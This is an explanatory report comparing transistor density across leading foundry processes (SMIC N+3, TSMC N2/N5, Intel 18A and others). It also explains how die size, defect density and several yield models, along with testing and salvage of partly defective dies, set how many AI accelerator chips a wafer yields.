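The widely quoted 38% density gap between N+3 and 18A is correct only as a share of 18A's density. STEEL Team and colleagues write that N+3 is 38% less dense than 18A's dense library (113 against 184), which makes 18A 62% denser than N+3. WireByte's *Huawei's SMIC Chip Outperforms Intel* (2026) instead describes 18A as roughly 38% denser than N+3, which would put 18A at 156, 15% too low.

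Other coverage wrongly reported that SMIC's process was denser. PULSE's *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (2026), a page that collects news on the subject, lists a Huawei Central headline giving the Kirin chip "10% higher transistor density than Intel". The 10% is almost certainly the difference in metal pitch, since SMIC's 32.5 nm is 9.7% less than Intel's 36 nm. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* was more careful and reported that 18A was both denser and more efficient.

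By the same formula, N+3 is 5% denser than N6 and 18% less dense than N5, so the "5 nm" label in press reports overstates its density.

### Current processes side by side

The density figures for the newest processes rest on evidence of very different quality. For N5 and N+3, analysts measured finished chips. For 18A, Intel published the dimensions, which anyone can put into the formula. There is less evidence for TSMC's N2. Jones (2025) complained in *IEDM 2025* that TSMC's paper introducing N2 gave no pitches or SRAM cell size.

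TechInsights, where Scotten Jones works, estimated the transistor densities of the "2 nm" processes before any chips made on them were on sale. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 process nodes compared* gives the estimates as 313 MTr/mm² for N2, 238 for 18A and 231 for Samsung's SF2. For TSMC and Samsung, TechInsights applied the companies' announced density gains to its own measurements of their 3 nm processes. For 18A, it used its own pitch estimates.

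The other set of figures comes from enthusiasts who apply Bohr's formula to whatever dimensions they can find. Nenni's *2nm Leaked Logic Density Comparison from X (Rapidus TSMC, Intel Samsung)*, a discussion thread on SemiWiki's forum, lists densities of 237 for N2 and about 185 for 18A. The thread began with a leaked chart that also covered 2HP, which the Japanese start-up Rapidus plans to put into production in 2027. TrendForce's *Rapidus 2HP Reportedly Surpasses Intel 18A Logic Density* (2025) repeats the chart's numbers.

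For N3P, Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 18A production starts before TSMC’s competing N2 tech* quotes only a WikiChip range of 180 to 220. The closest detailed figure is for N3E, N3P's parent process, whose densest library alternates taller and shorter rows with an average height of 143 nm.

| Process | CGP (nm) | Cell height, dense library (nm) | M0 pitch (nm) | Logic density (MTr/mm²) | Who measured or estimated it |
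|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N5 | 51 | 210 | 28 | 138 | Measured on an Apple chip by Angstronomics |
| TSMC N3P | 48 (N3E) | 143 (N3E) | – | 180–220; N3E 215 | Range from WikiChip, in Tom's Hardware; N3E estimates from Angstronomics and Nenni's thread |
| TSMC N2 | 48 | 130 | – | 237 or 313 | Estimates: 237 in Nenni's thread, 313 by TechInsights |
| Intel 18A | 50 | 160 | 32 (36 in Panther Lake) | 184 or 238 | 184 calculated from Intel's published dimensions; 238 estimated by TechInsights |
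| Samsung SF2 | – | – | – | 231 | Estimate by TechInsights |
| SMIC N+3 | 57 | 228 | 32.5 | 113 | Measured on a Huawei chip by STEEL Team and colleagues |
| Rapidus 2HP | 45 | 138 | – | 237 | Unconfirmed leak about a company target for 2027, in TrendForce |

TechInsights' density figures are 29% above the formula's result for 18A and 32% above it for N2. Participants in the forum thread suggest, but do not settle, that the firm may assume the densest possible library for each process, or that the new ribbon transistors need a correction that the simple formula lacks. For 18A, the formula's lower figure is safer because it uses dimensions that Intel published after TechInsights made its estimate. The N2 estimate multiplies a measured density by a company's claimed improvement, the same method analysts used to get 171 for N5.

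N2 is 29% denser than 18A by the formula and 32% denser according to TechInsights, so the ratio hardly depends on the method. A forecaster can use either set of figures, but mixing them distorts the comparison. Putting N+3's formula figure of 113 beside TechInsights' 238 for 18A would make Intel's lead look like a factor of 2.1, when the formula gives 1.6. SF2 has only a TechInsights figure, which is about level with the firm's 238 for 18A. TechInsights has since taken apart a Samsung phone chip made on SF2, but its public summary, *Samsung Exynos 2600 (2nm SF2) Process Analysis* (2026), gives no dimensions.

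The Rapidus row is the least reliable. The leaked figures of 184.21 for 18A and 236.17 for N2 match, to the last digit, the formula's results for 50 × 160 nm and 48 × 130 nm. Whoever made the chart probably ran public estimates through the same formula, so the leak does not independently confirm them. The 45 nm gate pitch for 2HP is also tighter than the 48 nm that STEEL Team and colleagues regard as the practical limit. TrendForce repeats an explanation that back-side power lowers 18A's density by taking up front-side wiring, but this contradicts Intel's measurements of smaller blocks.

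### Dense cells, fast cells and whole chips

Every figure in the table describes the densest library, and few chips consist entirely of dense cells. TSMC's N5 also has a library with three fins per transistor, for circuits that must run fast. This library's cells are 280 nm tall with a 57 nm gate pitch, and Angstronomics calculates their density as 92 MTr/mm², a third less than N5's headline figure.

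Which of two processes is denser can depend on the libraries compared. Intel 4 offers a single library, with three fins and a density of 123, which is below N5's dense library and well above its fast one. The density gain from one generation to the next also depends on the library. A contributor to SemiWiki's forum calculated the gain from N7 to N5 as a factor of 1.49 for dense cells and 1.2 for fast ones.

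Finished chips also differ in how close they come to the library figure. Apple's A14 averaged 134 MTr/mm² on N5, or 97% of the dense library's figure. Nvidia's H100, made on 4N, a process in the same family, has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, or 98 MTr/mm² (71%). A forecaster who multiplied the H100's area by the library figure would expect 112 billion transistors. The percentage also varies among accelerators. If all 336 billion of Rubin's transistors are on its two reticle-sized compute dies, they average about 196 MTr/mm², roughly 90% of the 215 for N3E.

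Wiring accounts for some of this variation. Cells reach their theoretical density only when designers can fill the rows completely, and designers often leave gaps because there is no room for the wires above. Intel says that moving the power wires to the back of the chip made it 8% to 10% easier to complete the wiring on 18A. This lets designers pack the cells more tightly, but Bohr density doesn't capture that benefit.

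### SRAM has barely shrunk

Accelerators hold a lot of SRAM because calculations run faster when their data is already on the die. The usual SRAM cell stores one bit in six transistors, and its dimensions have long been close to their limits. The Tom's Hardware article *TSMC's N2 process has a major advantage over Intel's 18A* gives a high-density cell size of 0.021 square micrometres for N5, N3E and Intel 18A, and 0.0175 for N2.

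Logic density rose by 56% from N5 to N3E, while the SRAM cell stayed the same size. TSMC's own figures for complete memory arrays are only slightly better, with gains of 6% from N5 to N3E and 11% from N3E to N2 (Schilling, 2026, *N2X tritt in den Hintergrund*). TSMC expects a larger gain, 28%, with A14.

A chip that mixes circuits therefore shrinks much less than its logic does. When TSMC advertises "chip density", it assumes that half the chip is logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog circuits, which handle continuous signals and hardly shrink at all. Suppose a 100 mm² chip on N5 has that mix:

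- The 50 mm² of logic shrinks to 32 mm² on N3E.
- The 30 mm² of SRAM shrinks to about 28 mm².
- The 20 mm² of analog circuits stays the same size.

The new chip measures 80 mm². The saving is 20%, although the logic alone shrank by 36%.

SMIC's disadvantage is also smaller in memory than in logic. STEEL Team and colleagues estimate N+3's high-density SRAM cell at 0.026 square micrometres, about the size of the cell on TSMC's 7 nm-class processes. Intel's 18A leads N+3 by 62% in logic but by only 24% in SRAM. Part of SMIC's recent progress in memory was catching up, because N+2's cells were unusually large for their class.

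Memory density depends on more than cell size, because an array also needs circuits to read and write the cells. Jones calculates that the cells filled only about two thirds of TSMC's 7 nm array, and the share changes from one generation to the next. In the Kirin 9030, the largest cache reaches 66% of its theoretical density and the fastest about 59%. Sources disagree about 18A for this reason. Tom's Hardware uses the cell size to derive about 32 megabits per square millimetre for 18A, against 38 for N2. Wccftech's *Intel 18A Process Reportedly Comes With SRAM Density On Par With TSMC* reports 38.1 for a large array on 18A, which would put it level with N2. Both 18A figures can be right if cells fill more of Intel's arrays than the standard two thirds.

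### Speed and power

Two processes of equal density can differ widely in how fast their transistors switch and how much power they use. N+3 matches N6 in density, but the Kirin 9030 competes with phone processors made on TSMC's newer N4 and N3P. One of Apple's efficiency cores, the small cores that handle light work, does 20% more integer work than Huawei's largest core while drawing 1 W instead of 4.5 W, or about 5.4 times as much work per watt.

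The manufacturing process cannot explain all of that. Apple and Huawei design different cores, and Apple was ahead even on an older process. The large core in its 2020 M1, which TSMC made on N5, is 57% faster than Huawei's at a similar 4.5 W, though N5 is only about a fifth denser than N+3. STEEL Team and colleagues attribute Huawei's deficit both to the process, whose transistors need a higher voltage to reach a given speed, and to the core design.

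Intel's 18A-P allows a cleaner test because it refines 18A and keeps the same design rules. Intel gives it the same 50 nm gate pitch and the same two cell heights, so its Bohr density is identical. Intel reports that it runs 9% faster at the same power, or uses 18% less power at the same speed. The improvement comes from better contacts, lower resistance and new transistor options, none of which changes the size of a cell.

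Energy efficiency matters for AI chips because electricity and cooling limit how many processors a data center can run. A company that leads in density but not in efficiency can fit more transistors on a die than it can power and cool when they all switch at full speed.

### What a forecaster can infer from density

Density is most useful for estimating how much silicon a given design needs. At the formula's densities, a die at the reticle limit could hold at most 97 billion logic transistors on N+3, 118 billion on N5 and 184 billion on N3E. If designers fill the same share of the space on each process, SMIC needs about 1.9 times as much wafer area on N+3 as TSMC needs on N3E for the same number of logic transistors. The difference would be smaller for a design with a lot of SRAM. The ratio does not account for yield, which depends on defects and die size.

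The density of a stacked chip depends on which area is used to calculate it. Huawei plans to stack layers of active logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding, and says this will bring it to the density of a foundry "14A" process by 2031. Its roadmap shows 295 MTr/mm² for that year, but Huawei counts the transistors in all layers and divides by the area of a single layer. STEEL Team and colleagues apply the same method to AMD's MI450X accelerator, which has an N2 die on top of an N3P die, and get 460 MTr/mm² for 2026. The relevant area for wafer supply is the total across all layers, because a chip with two stacked layers takes two dies' worth of wafer. Stacking therefore raises density per package without reducing the number of wafers a foundry must process per transistor.

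Forecasts of future density are less reliable than measurements, and their reliability depends on the method. STEEL Team and colleagues calculate that a hypothetical SMIC N+4 process with a 198 nm cell height and a 54 nm gate pitch could reach 138 million transistors per mm², level with N5. Reaching that density would require quadruple patterning on more layers and would probably take longer and cost more than the step from N+2 to N+3 did. The estimate starts from physical dimensions, so readers can check each assumption.

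Company targets cannot be checked this way. Tom's Hardware's *Leading-edge foundry roadmaps for TSMC, Intel and Samsung* lists a 1.3-fold density gain for Intel's 14A over 18A and a 1.23-fold gain in logic density for TSMC's A14 over N2. Each company gives its gain only relative to its own previous process. If 14A meets its target and the gain applies to logic cells, Intel would reach about 239 MTr/mm² around 2028, roughly N2's density today. TSMC's A14, which has a similar name and is due the same year, would reach about 290 MTr/mm².

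## How defects and die size set the number of usable dies

Transistor density determines how much silicon area a design needs. Larger dies reduce output because fewer fit on a wafer and each is more likely to contain a fatal defect.

### Fitting rectangles on a circle

Engineers often estimate gross dies per wafer with this formula:

**gross dies = π(d ÷ 2)² ÷ S − πd ÷ √(2S)**

The diameter of the wafer is d, and the area of one die is S. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, which would give the number of dies if they could fill the circle completely. The second term subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. The edge is πd long, and a square die measures √(2S) from corner to corner. A partial die takes up at most one such diagonal of the edge, as Jason explained in *dies per wafer formula* on an engineering forum, so dividing πd by √(2S) gives a rough count of the dies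 lost.

The die in Nvidia's H100 measures 814 mm². Dividing the area of a 300 mm wafer by the die area gives 86.8, and subtracting 23.4 for edge losses leaves 63 whole dies. For a 100 mm² die, about the size of a phone processor, the same calculation gives 706.9 − 66.6, or 640. The H100 die is about eight times as large, but only about a tenth as many fit on a wafer, because edge losses remove 27% of the ideal count for the large die and only 9% for the small one.

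Fabs also can't make working dies right up to the wafer's edge. Epoch AI allows for a loss of 3 mm all round, and using the resulting diameter of 294 mm lowers the two counts to 60 and 613. The saw also needs a lane between neighbouring dies. With lanes 0.1 mm wide, the small die's count falls to 601, while the large die's stays at 60. The online die calculator from TechInsights takes both allowances as inputs, along with the number of positions the fab uses for test structures instead of dies.

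The formula ignores the shape of the die and the placement of the grid, which can matter more than either allowance. If the 814 mm² die is 26 mm wide and 31.3 mm tall, with the same lanes and the same 3 mm loss, 67 dies fit when one is centred on the wafer, in rows of 3, 7, 9, 9, 11, 9, 9, 7 and 3. Shifting the grid sideways by half a die reduces that to 62. *Investigation of gross die per wafer formulas* (de Vries, 2005) tested several formulas against exact counts and fitted coefficients that make them accurate enough for most purposes. AnySilicon, a website for chip buyers, recommends asking the foundry for the final number. Forecasters usually can't do that, but 63 is a fair working figure for the H100 die.

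### Randomly scattered defects

Leachman's lecture notes *Yield Modeling and Analysis* (2014) define a defect as any physical anomaly that makes a circuit fail, such as a particle that joins two wires, a pinhole in an insulating layer or a flake of photoresist. The defect density, D0, is the average number of defects per square centimetre.

The simplest yield model assumes that defects land independently, with an equal chance of landing anywhere, and that one is enough to kill a die. Take a wafer of area W with n defects on it. The chance that one particular defect misses a die of area A is 1 − A ÷ W. The die works only if all n defects miss it, and the chance of that is (1 − A ÷ W)ⁿ. Since D0 is n ÷ W, n equals D0 × W. When the wafer is much larger than the die, the expression comes very close to

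**Y = exp(−A × D0)**

This is the Poisson model, named after the probability distribution for counts of rare, independent events. At a D0 of 0.1, a 300 mm wafer has about 71 defects. For the 8.14 cm² H100 die, the exact expression gives a yield of 44.1% and the exponential gives 44.3%.

A × D0 is the average number of defects per die, here 0.814. Yield falls exponentially as this number rises, so large dies are especially sensitive to defect density. The H100 die's yield would rise to 67% at a D0 of 0.05 and fall to 1.7% at 0.5, or about one good die on a wafer of 63. A 100 mm² die would yield 95%, 90% and 61% at densities of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. The journalist Cutress (2020) wrote in *Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm* that anything below 0.5 is usually a good defect density. That is reasonable for a phone processor, but a large accelerator die would be uneconomical to make at 0.5.

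Defect densities add across layers, so D0 is the sum of the layers' densities and the die's yield is the product of the layers' yields. This gives a rough way to estimate how much multi-patterning lowers yield. Cutress (2019), in *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020*, estimated that TSMC's N5 takes 75 to 80 masks with EUV and might have taken more than 110 without it. If defects rose in proportion to the masks, a D0 of 0.10 would become about 0.14, and the H100 die's yield would drop from 44% to 33%. The proportionality is only an assumption, since some steps add more defects than others, but SMIC, which has to do without EUV, does lose yield in this way.

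Two designs of the same size can also have different yields on the same process. A particle that lands in an empty part of the layout does no harm, and a small one may not reach from one wire to the next. The critical area is the part of a layout where a defect would cause a failure. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Yield Modeling* (2008), defects close in size to the smallest features cause most failures, because smaller ones rarely break anything and larger ones are scarce. A forecaster who puts the full die area into the formula is assuming that D0 counts only the defects that would be fatal to a design of average vulnerability.

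### Clustered defects

Defects tend to come in groups. A scratch crosses several dies, a machine sheds particles onto one batch of wafers, and a badly controlled film fails in a ring near the wafer's edge. Bohn (1995) notes that the variance of the defect count can be ten times the mean, whereas the Poisson distribution requires the two to be equal.

Clustering raises yield at a given D0, because a second defect does no further harm to a die that is already ruined. A drawing in UMBC's *Economics*, a university lecture, shows a wafer with 22 dies, of which 12 are usable when the defects are spread out and 17 when they are clustered.

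The physicist's way of handling this is to let the defect density itself vary. Suppose that half of a foundry's wafers have no defects and half have a D0 of 0.2, so the average is 0.1. The H100 die would yield 100% on the clean wafers and 20% on the others, or 60% overall. If every wafer had a D0 of 0.1, the yield would be 44%. Murphy (1964), in *Cost-size optima of monolithic integrated circuits*, introduced this idea at Bell Telephone Laboratories, in a paper about how large a circuit should be to minimise cost. Murphy's general formula averages the Poisson yield over all possible densities:

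**Y = ∫ exp(−A × D) f(D) dD**

The function f(D) describes how common each defect density D is. Murphy observed a bell-shaped distribution and replaced it with a triangle, running from zero to 2 × D0 and peaking at D0, to make the integral easy to solve. Stapper (1991) later showed in *On Murphy's yield integral* that the bell curve also has an exact solution, so the triangle had not been necessary.

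Three choices of f(D) give the formulas that analysts still use:

- Murphy's triangle gives Y = [(1 − exp(−A × D0)) ÷ (A × D0)]².
- In 1967 R. B. Seeds chose an exponential distribution, in which low densities are the most common and a few places are very dirty. It gives Y = 1 ÷ (1 + A × D0).
- A gamma distribution gives the negative binomial model, Y = (1 + A × D0 ÷ α)^(−α). The clustering parameter α is small when defects cluster strongly.

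The negative binomial model reproduces the Seeds formula when α is 1, comes close to Murphy's when α is about 4 to 5, and is practically the Poisson model when α is 10 or more. MIT's lecture gives 1.5 to 2 as typical for memory chips and microprocessors.

| Model | Yield of an 814 mm² die at D0 = 0.05 | At D0 = 0.1 | At D0 = 0.5 | Good dies out of 63 at D0 = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 67% | 44% | 1.7% | 28 |
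| Murphy | 67% | 47% | 5.8% | 29 |
| Negative binomial, α = 2 | 69% | 51% | 11% | 32 |
| Seeds | 71% | 55% | 20% | 35 |

The four yield models give similar estimates when defect density is low, but their estimates differ by a factor of twelve when it is high. They also agree closely for small dies, with all four giving the 100 mm² die a yield of 90% or 91% at a D0 of 0.1.

A fifth formula, the Bose–Einstein model, applies the Seeds formula once for each "critical" layer (the layers where most fatal defects occur) and multiplies the results. Its defect density is therefore per layer. With ten critical layers at 0.01 each, the model gives the H100 die a yield of 46%, about the same as the Poisson model gives with a defect density of 0.1 over the whole process. A reader who copied the 0.01 without its model and took it for a whole-process figure would expect 92%.

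### Models against factory data

Factory data are mostly evidence against the Poisson model for large dies. *Yield Prediction for Integrated Circuits Manufacturing Through Hierarchical Bayesian Modeling* fitted four statistical models to a manufacturer's wafer maps and found that Poisson regression consistently underestimated the true yield because of clustering. Negative binomial regression was more reliable.

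The evidence for choosing between the clustered models is older and less consistent. Krueger, whose dissertation reviews the early papers, writes that Seeds' data confirmed Murphy's prediction that defect density varies, but showed higher yields than Murphy's formula gave. However, a 1990 review by J. A. Cunningham concluded that the Seeds formula could be grossly inaccurate, as could Y = exp(−√(A × D0)), which Gordon Moore had published as the best description of Intel's factories. *On a composite model to the IC yield problem* (Stapper, 1975) had already shown that a negative binomial model with two parameters fitted Moore's data as well as a more complicated model did.

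The negative binomial model prevailed largely because it is flexible, and the US industry's 1997 roadmap adopted it, according to Semiconductor Digest. But it requires a value for α. Cunningham found that calculating α from the mean and variance of defect counts gave scattered results, some of them negative and so meaningless. The model also breaks down when clustering is severe. A forecaster without factory data can reasonably use an α of 2 and treat the Poisson and Seeds results as the ends of a range.

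A forecaster must use the same model to infer defect density from yield and to predict yield from defect density. If half of the 814 mm² dies on a process work, the implied D0 is 0.085 defects per cm² under Poisson, 0.102 under the negative binomial with an α of 2, and 0.123 under Seeds. Putting the Seeds density into the Poisson formula would give a yield of 37% instead of the observed 50%.

The danger is greater when the known yield comes from a small die. In December 2019 TSMC announced an average yield of about 80% on an N5 test chip. Cutress calculated that the chip measured about 18 mm², used an online calculator to derive a D0 of 1.27, and projected a yield of 32% for a 100 mm² phone processor. The calculator's numbers match Murphy's formula. Starting from the same 80%, the Poisson model gives 29% for the phone processor and the Seeds model 42%.

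### Losses that defect density leaves out

Some dies fail without any stray particle. Engineers call a loss systematic when it has a repeatable cause in the process or the design and shows up as a pattern. Examples include a film that is always too thin near the wafer's edge, a feature that the scanner sometimes fails to print because the wafer isn't level, and a layout that follows the design rules but prints badly. To allow for these, a yield model needs another factor:

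**Y = Ys × exp(−A × D0)**

Ys is what the yield would be without random defects. Leachman gives two ways to find it, which measure slightly different things.

The first is "windowing", in which an engineer takes a map of good and bad dies, groups neighbouring dies in pairs, and treats each pair as one die of twice the area that works only if both halves do. Groups of three, four and more give further data points. Random losses grow with the size of the group, so the engineer can fit a line to the logarithm of yield against area. The line's slope gives D0, and its value at zero area gives Ys.

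The second method starts with the die position that has the highest yield. In one of Leachman's examples, engineers averaged the results of 755 wafers at each position. The overall yield was 43.1%, but the best of the 372 positions with no obvious pattern of losses reached 57%. Part of that difference was due to chance, because the best of 372 positions will beat the average even if all of them have the same underlying yield. After a correction for chance, the yield with random defects alone was 51.8%. Dividing 43.1% by 51.8% gives a systematic yield of about 83%.

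Leachman and Neil Berglund applied the second method to 11 devices at five companies in a survey in 2002 and 2003. Systematic losses exceeded random losses in eight of the 11. Overall yield ranged from 36% to 94%, and losses at the edge of the wafer were the most common systematic problem. The processes were old even then, from 350 nm to 130 nm, so the percentages don't carry over to N3. Part of the result also depends on definitions, because the survey classed an abnormal burst of particles as systematic, while many factories would call it a defect problem. The factories worked on the problems they could see, a habit that probably persists, and inspection machines detect particles more easily than subtle faults in a pattern.

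The split between systematic and random losses strongly affects the result when a forecaster scales a yield from one die size to another. If half of the losses on TSMC's N5 test chip were systematic, the proportion Leachman and Berglund assumed when they compared factories, Ys would be 90% and D0 would be 0.66. The projected yield for a 100 mm² die would then be 47%, compared with 29% from the plain Poisson model.

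Parametric losses are dies that have no broken circuit but run too slowly or draw too much power to meet the specification, usually because a dimension such as line width has drifted from its target. The foundry can't assign these losses a defect density, and the number of dies lost depends on how strict the customer is. Krueger cites research that found parametric losses larger than defect losses in the start-up phase of a new process. A recorded MIT OpenCourseWare lecture describes a process in which only about 30 of every 100 chips made reach a customer, and even those vary in performance.

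Press coverage of Intel's 18A process shows how easily these categories get confused. TechSpot's *Intel troubled 18A chip process finally running smoothly* reports a claim by the analyst firm BlueFin that Intel had solved its yield problems on 18A. It puts the defect density of mature processes at 0.1 to 0.2 and relays a suggestion that 18A had probably reached the lower end of that range. Tom's Hardware's *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims* concludes only that if yields no longer vary widely from one wafer to the next, Intel has removed a systematic problem, but its defect density and parametric yield may still be short of their targets. This narrower reading is safer, because yields can be consistent across wafers and still be low.

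### How defect density falls

Factories improve a process by repeatedly finding and fixing the largest source of failures, which the industry calls yield learning. Each fix exposes the next problem, which the previous one had hidden. Transistor problems usually dominate at first, and wiring problems emerge later. Each cycle takes weeks or months, because engineers must process wafers, test them, find the faulty spot in a failed die and change a step. The number of wafers moving through the line is therefore one of the main limits on the speed of learning.

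For the 350 nm to 180 nm generations, Leachman describes the share of dies lost as falling by a steady percentage every month, on average 4.4% at 350 nm, 4.0% at 250 nm and 6.5% at 180 nm. At 6.5% a month, the loss halves in a little over ten months. Rates differed widely between factories, ranging from 2.1% to 12% a month at 180 nm. Intel has mentioned 7% a month for 18A. That would be close to the 180 nm average if it meant a reduction in losses, but it is unclear from the press reports whether it does.

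TSMC's N5 improved much faster than these averages. The test chip of December 2019 implied a D0 of about 1.27. By August 2020 TSMC reported 0.10 to 0.11 and expected to go below 0.10 in the following quarter. N7 had reached 0.09 three quarters after volume production began. The twelvefold drop in eight months probably overstates N5's improvement, because Cutress inferred the first figure from a chip without the repair circuits that normally compensate for faulty memory, and that figure may include systematic losses. Even a fivefold drop, though, would greatly reduce the cost of each usable large die.

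At a D0 of 1.27, a wafer of 100 mm² phone processors would have had about 205 good dies under Murphy's formula, while a wafer of H100-sized dies would have averaged 0.6. This difference explains much of why phone chips usually reach a new process before accelerators. TSMC's first N5 chips went into phones in 2020, and Nvidia announced the H100 on the same family in 2022. Phone makers also order enough chips to spread the high cost of a new design. Their orders give the foundry the wafers it needs to learn to reduce defects, and pay for most of that learning before accelerator designers start using the process.

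Yield learning also raises output much more for accelerators than for phone chips. When D0 falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the Poisson yield of the 100 mm² die rises from 74% to 90%, so the same wafers produce 22% more good dies. The yield of the 814 mm² die rises from 9% to 44%, a fivefold increase in output. A forecast that holds yield constant during a new accelerator's first year will miss growth in output that requires no new factory.

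TSMC departed from the usual order with N2. Jacobs, in *TSMC's 2nm N2 process officially enters volume production*, reports that the launch in late 2025 covered both phone chips and processors for AI and high-performance computing. TSMC had some reason for confidence, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*. The company said that N2's defect density two quarters before mass production was lower than that of N3, N5 and N7 at the same stage. It credited production volume and the variety of products, since more designs expose more kinds of fault. However, the article describes TSMC's chart as showing N2 starting above N5 and then closely following N3.

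TSMC's later statements also compare N2 favorably with its own earlier nodes. In April 2026, N2's yield learning was ahead of N3's, according to TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026). In May, TSMC told its technology forum that N2 had reached the previous generation's defect standard two quarters early, according to 高's *快訊／台積電秀肌肉！CoWoS良率98% 2奈米量產超前2季達標* in the Taiwanese outlet ETtoday. By July, customers had completed four times as many tape-outs (finished designs handed over for manufacture) for N2 as they had for N3 at the same stage, according to Wang's *TSMC says 2nm has four times as many tape-outs as 3nm* (2026). A forecaster can't use these comparisons in a yield formula without a figure for the older node.

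### Why smaller dies help only after testing

Splitting a large die in two doesn't raise the yield of the finished product if the halves are joined without testing, as windowing shows. At a D0 of 0.1, half of an 814 mm² die has a Poisson yield of 66.6%. The chance that two untested halves both work is 66.6% × 66.6%, or 44.3%, the same as the yield of the single large die, because a defect in either half still ruins the product.

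Testing helps because the packager can discard a bad half, keep the good one beside it, and match that one with any other good die.

The two halves also need circuits to communicate with each other. If these add 10% to the total area, each half measures about 448 mm², and the formula gives 126 gross dies per wafer, compared with 63 for the single die. The table shows how many complete accelerators one wafer can supply under the Poisson model, before any packaging losses.

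| D0 | One 814 mm² die | Two 448 mm² dies, untested | Two 448 mm² dies, tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 41.9 | 40.3 | 50.4 |
| 0.1 | 27.9 | 25.7 | 40.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 6.7 |

Without testing, the split design is worse at every defect density because of its extra area. With testing, it supplies 20% more accelerators per wafer on a very clean process, 44% more at a D0 of 0.1, and six times as many at 0.5. Splitting is therefore most attractive to a company whose foundry has a high defect density, and Huawei has moved to smaller dies with its Ascend 950.

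Splitting a large die helps less when defects cluster, because clustered defects ruin fewer large dies than the same number of scattered ones. At a D0 of 0.1, the gain is 32% under the negative binomial model with an α of 2, compared with 44% under the Poisson model. Both models show a gain, but a forecaster who uses Poisson will overestimate the advantage of split designs and underestimate the yield of large single dies.

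Packaging failures offset part of the gain, because each additional die adds connections that can fail. Epoch AI puts the yield of the established version of CoWoS at 95% to 99%. The version that Nvidia adopted for Blackwell, which joins two large dies, started with a lower yield and improved through 2025. In May 2026, TSMC claimed a 98% yield for its largest packages in production, which are 5.5 times the reticle limit.

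At a packaging yield of 95%, the 40 accelerators in the middle row of the table become 38, still well above the 28 from the single-die design. If only logic wafers are counted, the split design keeps its advantage until packaging yield falls to about 69%. But the two failed packages also waste 16 stacks of HBM, if each accelerator carries eight. When memory is the scarcest input, a split design with more packaging failures lowers total output.

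Nvidia's Rubin GPU uses two dies to get past the reticle limit, but each die is still very large and so has a poor yield. About 59 dies fit on a wafer, and at a D0 of 0.1 defects per cm², 42% of them work, which is enough for 12 GPUs. Pairing the dies without testing them first would give about five working GPUs. Nvidia can get more than 12 by selling some partly defective dies with the faulty units switched off.

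## What published yield percentages do and do not say

Companies and journalists nearly always publish yield as a percentage, which applies to one die of one size, rather than as a defect density (D0), which applies to every die made on a process. Under the Poisson model, a 50% yield on a 100 mm² phone processor implies a D0 of 0.69 defects per cm². The same yield on an 800 mm² accelerator implies a D0 of 0.09, which was the figure for TSMC's N7 three quarters after volume production began. At these defect densities, the first process would produce one working accelerator die out of 256, and 92% of the phone processors made on the second would work.

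In December 2024, a week after losing his job as Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger wrote that anyone who judges a process by percentage yield without giving the die size "doesn't understand semiconductor yield". Wccftech's *Ousted Intel CEO steps in to defend the firm's 18A process* reproduces the post. Gelsinger had a record to defend, but he is right that a yield percentage isn't enough to judge a process without the die size.

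### Five things that people call yield

Knowing the die area doesn't settle the matter, because people use "yield" for several different shares. Suppose a foundry makes an 814 mm² die, the size of the one in Nvidia's H100, on a process with a D0 of 0.1. It could honestly report any of these figures:

- **Line yield** is the share of wafers that survive to the end of the line. Assume 95%.
- **Test-chip yield** would be 98% on an 18 mm² chip, about the size of TSMC's first N5 test chip.
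- **The share of dies with no fault** would be 44%.
- **The share of dies good enough to sell**, including those with faulty units switched off, would be about 67%, on assumptions set out below.
- **Finished packages as a share of all dies on the wafers started** would be 60%, if each package holds one die and 95% of packages work.

Besides their size, test chips make a process look better because they often consist mainly of SRAM. Its repeating pattern makes faults easy to find, and designers can add spare rows to replace faulty ones. Logic test chips benefit less from such repairs. TechNode's *TSMC boosts 2nm test chip yield by 6%* (2024) describes a social media post, since removed from view, in which a TSMC employee claimed a 6% improvement on N2 test chips. The employee did not disclose whether the chips were SRAM or logic, so the 6% cannot be converted into a yield for AI chips.

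Reported yields for Samsung's "2 nm" process differ by about 15 percentage points depending on which losses are counted. TrendForce's *Samsung 2nm Yields Reportedly at ~55%, Below Mass Production Threshold* (2026) cites an April report in a Korean newspaper that put the yield in the mid-50s, falling to about 40% after the later stages of production. Gülen (2026), in *Samsung 2nm yield hits 55% but remains below mass production goal*, attributes the drop to packaging losses and to chips that run too slowly. A forecaster should subtract those losses from the 55% figure but not from the 40% figure, which already accounts for them.

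### Selling dies that have faults

Large accelerators consist mostly of repeated blocks, so a designer can include more blocks than the product needs and switch off the bad ones. In Nvidia's H100 the repeated block is the streaming multiprocessor (SM), a group of arithmetic units with its own scheduler and memory. Nvidia's published specifications give 144 SMs for the full die and 132 for the main version of the H100. A version on a plug-in card has 114. Salvage works like this:

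1. Test equipment checks each die on the finished wafer and records which SMs fail.
2. If no more than 12 SMs are bad, Nvidia can sell the die as the main version. It disables the bad SMs, which come in pairs, and then enough good ones to bring the count down to exactly 132, so that every H100 looks the same to software.
3. If between 13 and 30 are bad, the die can still go into the plug-in card.
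4. If the fault is in a circuit that the whole die depends on, Nvidia has to throw the die away.

Up to 8% of the SMs can therefore fail in the main version and 21% in the plug-in card. Nvidia does not publish how much of the die the SMs cover, so this estimate assumes half and treats any defect in the other half as fatal. At a D0 of 0.1, each half has an average of 0.41 defects. The half without SMs has a 67% chance of no defects, and the SM half has less than a one-in-a-million chance of more defects than the spares can cover. So 67% of dies are sellable, although only 44% are faultless. A wafer with 63 dies gives 42 H100s, compared with 28 if only faultless dies could be sold.

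| D0 | Dies with no fault | Dies good enough to sell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 67% | 82% |
| 0.1 | 44% | 67% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1.7% | 13% |

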